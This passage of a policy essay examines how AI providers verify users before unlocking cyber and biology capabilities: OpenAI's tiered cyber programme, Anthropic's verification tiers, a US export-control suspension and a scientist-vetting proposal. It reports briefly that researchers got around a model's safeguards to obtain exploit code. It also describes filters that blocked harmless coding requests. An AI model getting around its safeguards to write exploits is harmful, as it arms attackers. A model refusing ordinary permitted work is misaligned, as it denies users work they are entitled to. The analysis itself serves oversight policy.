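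The check may not catch 90% of every kind of bad actor. Suppose that half of the 80 bad actors who ask are amateurs, and the check catches 90% of them. The other half are professionals with front companies or stolen documents, and it catches 10% of those. It would catch 36 amateurs and 4 professionals, and about 1 flag in 6 would still be right. The provider might be satisfied with that rate because it wouldn't know about the 36 professionals it let in.

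### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and invitation-only access for organisations that needed more permissive models. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate, because it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists large banks, Cisco, Cloudflare and Nvidia among the first organisations to join.

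Users can do ordinary programming without joining. Scrutiny usually begins when the safeguards stop security work and the user applies for access. In one example from May, the notice that the system had flagged a request also gave the address for applications.

OpenAI verifies individuals using a government identity document, know-your-customer checks through the company Persona, and other signals such as the health of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

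Users who pass these checks still do not get access to every capability. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a published flaw in React, a widely used set of web software. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw. It wrote the code for a verified defender, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger verification, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a local test service. GPT-5.5's safeguards still blocked verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

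In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as research into new flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

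Blue access therefore made almost no difference to the most dangerous requests in the test. It removes the separate system that screens requests, but the model's training still leads it to refuse them. Verified users in the lower tier therefore still face a strong capability restriction.

The same identity check also gives users less access as the models improve. By late 2026, OpenAI was reducing refusals for Blue users on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, which needed Red approval. Only organisations can apply for Red, and its strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. OpenAI describes its approach in terms of the actor view, but it largely bases its verification requirements on how capable the model is.

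### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic started with a much shorter access list. According to Axios, about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, when OpenAI was admitting thousands of people. In June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed some risky questions about security and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

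The public version shows how a cautious capability restriction can hinder legitimate users. Anthropic blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that a slight filter error or a partly successful jailbreak would not let the really dangerous ones through. It relaxed the filter in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public version could now find software flaws, but not write exploits for them, and that this change helped reduce interruptions in coding sessions by about 60%. Fable 5.1 still passed exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and research-level biology to Anthropic's Opus models, so users who asked for such work got weaker help instead of none.

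The content of a request triggers scrutiny here, as it usually does at OpenAI. A classifier stops the request, and a professional who needs the stronger model can apply through a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it opens | Main checks | Users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, and the organisation's word that its accounts are secure | No default limit; individuals can apply for themselves |
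| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing | Evidence of an established testing team or firm, and the organisation's word that it runs background checks | Up to 75 per organisation |
| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a detailed review with the US government | Up to 25 per organisation |

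Anthropic forbids some activities across all tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. The rule on stated intent will mostly catch careless people.

As the stakes rise, Anthropic looks less at the individual and more at the employer. For Red Team Access, Anthropic relies on the organisation to confirm that it runs background checks, and runs none itself. This is sensible because an employer can observe its staff every day and a provider cannot. But one careless or dishonest employer can then let in 75 people. The limits on numbers at least stop a large company from giving its whole staff access to the capability.

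The US government is involved in reviewing applications for the top tier and in developing the life sciences programme. This goes some way towards the partnerships that Hersman and Nelson wanted, because officials may know that an apparently ordinary applicant is a front for a weapons programme.

### A rule about users, prompted by a capability

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed a much blunter rule about who could use them. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used its export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality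 in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

A model's behaviour prompted this rule about people. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

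If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk beyond that of other available models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders could not weigh the two accounts. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) described a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries could misuse advanced models.

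Nationality is a poor way to find such people. Suppose foreigners hold half of the 10 million accounts in the earlier example and all 100 bad actors are foreign, the most favourable assumption for the ban. The provider would still shut out about 50,000 honest people for each bad actor. A foreign officer using an American's identity would get through. So would an American who meant harm, such as the one the FBI believes carried out the anthrax attacks.

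The order's breadth was also legally new. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it most likely rested on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain dealings. The department had often used this power to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Those orders named suspect organisations, whereas this one covered every foreigner in the world.

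On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Fable thus came back with a tighter restriction on capability, while Mythos, the other version of the model, was limited to approved customers.

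The episode may still change how providers treat their users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A provider that knew each user's nationality could have obeyed the June order without cutting off Americans. But it would have had to collect that information from every user beforehand, including the great majority who never ask for anything dangerous.

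### Letting universities vouch for their scientists

Cybersecurity filters can at least recognise a request to break into a computer. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters work much less well for biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Software can compare a design with known pathogens, but a truly new design may not resemble any of them, and nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether it would be harmful. They argue that a provider that can't judge the output should ask whether it trusts the user.

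One proposal has three layers of checks, modelled on banks' defences against money laundering. Scientists apply for access through their institution, which confirms who they are and vouches for the project. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust and sets a higher standard for more dangerous tools. It also turns away anyone on government lists of sanctioned people and terrorist groups, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

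Software then screens what the tool produces and compares it with the scientist's declared purpose. Someone developing a flu vaccine will naturally generate sequences that resemble parts of a virus, so a reviewer would check the alert and let the work continue. If a user who claimed to be studying mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, generated the same sequences, the reviewer would investigate further because the output didn't match the stated purpose, even though neither the user nor the sequences would be suspicious alone.

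The last layer checks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated alerts or access at unexpected times. A human has to approve any suspension. This design makes good use of repeated checks, because an institution's opinion, a sequence comparison and a record of behaviour are likely to fail for different reasons.

Its weakest point is the institution that vouches for the user. Bruce Ivins's laboratory would have vouched for him. Anthropic's chikungunya case is harder still, because the suspicion arose from the project's link to a military institute, and a letter from that institute would hardly have resolved it. Feldman and colleagues accept that states could set up front institutions and that a careful insider would be hard to catch. Their main claim is that verification would deter lone actors and make misuse easier to trace.

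They also expect companies to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access, so that someone banned from one tool cannot move to the next. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its scientists. They think this would make institutions more careful. It probably would make them vet users more carefully, but it could also tempt a university to keep quiet about a scientist it suspects.

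A mistaken entry on a shared list would shut a scientist out of many tools at once, and Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to each company. They expect little friction for legitimate researchers, who already need approval for experiments and grants, but an independent scientist would have to find an institution willing to act as sponsor. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside cutting-edge research to use these tools alone. That position is reasonable for software that can design whole genomes but harsh for simple protein models, though they would accept weaker credentials for those models.

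| Design | What triggers scrutiny | What reviewers check | What approval does not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber | An application, usually after a refusal | Identity, signals of trust, the intended security work | The most advanced requests, for Blue users; attacks on systems without permission, for everyone |
| Fable and Mythos | A blocked request, followed by an application | Identity, the employer's record and security, the need for the work | Extortion, mass destruction of data and other banned uses |
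| *Know Your Scientist* | Any application to use a tool, then outputs or habits that don't fit the stated purpose | The institution's word, exclusion lists, designs, behaviour over time | Designs that a reviewer has frozen |

*Know Your Scientist* is the only one of the three that proposes vetting every user of a tool from the start. This is feasible because few people need a protein design tool, and those who do are more like the 20,000 accounts that ask for something sensitive than the 10 million that don't. A company that applied the same policy to a general chatbot would have to vet all its users, most of whom don't ask for anything sensitive.

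### Banks, DNA companies and gun shops

Banks have long assessed risk from both the customer and the product. Under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, they consider both, along with the countries involved. Customer risk factors include needlessly complicated company ownership and a business that handles a lot of cash, while product risk factors include private banking and anonymous transactions. Banks investigate more deeply where the risk is higher and can do simpler checks where it is low.

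A bank following these standards can thus examine a politician's private account closely and a pensioner's savings account very little. But a criminal who uses stolen papers and makes a series of small, ordinary transfers may look exactly like the pensioner. Some banks have also responded to the rules by dropping whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones, instead of assessing them one by one. Feldman and colleagues take the huge volume of modern payments as a sign that bank checks don't unduly disrupt honest business. The volume shows that banking still works for most people, but it is poor evidence about the customers banks turned away.

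Gene synthesis is a closer parallel, because the product itself can be dangerous. Feldman and colleagues describe a 2024 US framework under which companies that make DNA to order compare orders with databases of worrying sequences and verify who is buying. The two checks depend on each other. A match with a dangerous virus gives the company a reason to ask whether the buyer has a proper use for it, and a vaccine laboratory can still get its order.

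AI providers could copy this quite easily, and Anthropic's programmes already resemble it. The copies would have the same weaknesses. A new design may match nothing in the database, and a buyer who splits an order among several companies may not show any one of them enough to cause alarm. An insider at the vaccine laboratory has valid credentials and a plausible reason to order.

American tort law addresses the problem after somebody has been hurt. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a supplier can be liable for the resulting injuries if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use the item dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Supreme Court of Florida applied the doctrine to a shop that had sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The shop could lawfully sell rifles, but it was at fault for selling one to a customer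 in that condition.

The legal doctrine of negligent entrustment applies the actor view and, unlike the screening of DNA orders, covers ordinary products. The textbook case is lending a car to a known drunk driver, although cars in general are not restricted to drivers vetted for good character. Applied to AI, the doctrine would focus on what a provider had already noticed about a user, such as a string of earlier requests about attacking a named person, and would place almost no burden on other customers.

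The doctrine would do nothing about a user with a stolen identity or a spotless record, because the provider would have had no reason to suspect either. It could also discourage companies from monitoring their customers, since what a company learns could later be held against it in court. Suppliers can't escape liability by ignoring obvious signs, but the doctrine gives them little reason to look for subtle ones. It is also unsettled whether an American court would apply the doctrine to a hosted model, because the traditional rule concerns physical goods and a provider sells a service.

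### What gets past the checks

To guard against stolen identities, a provider has to connect a real person with the account when someone applies, and make sure after approval that the same person is still using it. For the first check, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for the physical document and may require a live selfie, which should stop a thief who has only a scan of somebody's passport. For the second, OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to log in with a hardware security key since 1 September 2026, because criminals can't easily steal one through a fake website. Anthropic makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December will stop accepting long-lived keys even in its lowest tier.

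None of this prevents a verified person from lending or selling access to an account, and organised groups already pool accounts. Capability restrictions have an advantage here because a filter works the same way no matter who is logged in. Exempt accounts don't have that protection, which makes them the most worth stealing. It makes sense that both companies require the strongest account security from the users with the greatest access.

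Only continued observation offers much protection against vetted insiders, but it conflicts with confidentiality. Companies with trade secrets often want a provider to keep no record of what they ask. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires 30 days of data retention by default, with an exception for some cybersecurity customers. Anthropic is also introducing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Automated monitoring would still run, but the customer would do any human review by default.

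That arrangement should work well against a rogue employee at an honest company, since the employer knows far more about the employee than Anthropic does. It is much weaker if the company itself is dishonest, because a front company would be reviewing its own misconduct and Anthropic would depend on its automated system to detect it. Providers could reasonably do the human review themselves for organisations they know little about.

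Any design that checks users only when they make a sensitive request will miss harm from ordinary capabilities. Fake dating profiles and letters to suppliers don't trigger a filter for exploits or pathogens, so the people responsible never have to apply for access. To find them, the provider has to screen all of its accounts, and in the earlier example only 1 flag in 1,100 from such screening was correct.

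Intelligence can make that search manageable. Suppose a government agency or another provider supplies a list of 1,000 accounts linked to a known criminal group, and 50 of them belong to bad actors. The same check would catch 45 of those and wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than four in five flags would be right. A good tip helps under the actor view in the same way a sensitive request helps under the capability view, by reducing the number of people to examine and raising the share who are dangerous. Using a tip also doesn't require restricting ordinary work.

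A false lead from shared intelligence does more damage than a false alarm from a filter. A programmer whose request is blocked can rephrase it or use a weaker model, but someone wrongly named on a shared list may lose their account without learning why. Providers should therefore confirm shared intelligence against the account's own activity before they ban anyone, and give the user a real chance to appeal.

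The narrower checks also burden honest applicants. A small firm of penetration testers with no recognised accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier if it has at least two certified staff, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old. A firm that opened six months ago can't qualify that way, however good its people are, but an intelligence service could register a company, hire two certified testers and wait a year.

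Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest security tier in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks, but in October it warned that high demand was lengthening the wait for the middle tier. A defender dealing with a break-in can't wait two weeks. OpenAI wants to automate approval, which would help, but a determined fraudster can study an automated check and practise against it.

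Axios calls the companies "kingmakers" because their decisions about access now help determine which defenders have the best tools. A well-known bank with a compliance department will get through these procedures more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software that the bank depends on. Both companies let individuals apply for their lower tiers. But OpenAI's newest models now require an approval that only organisations can seek, so the volunteer may have to defend the software with an older model than the bank's security team uses.
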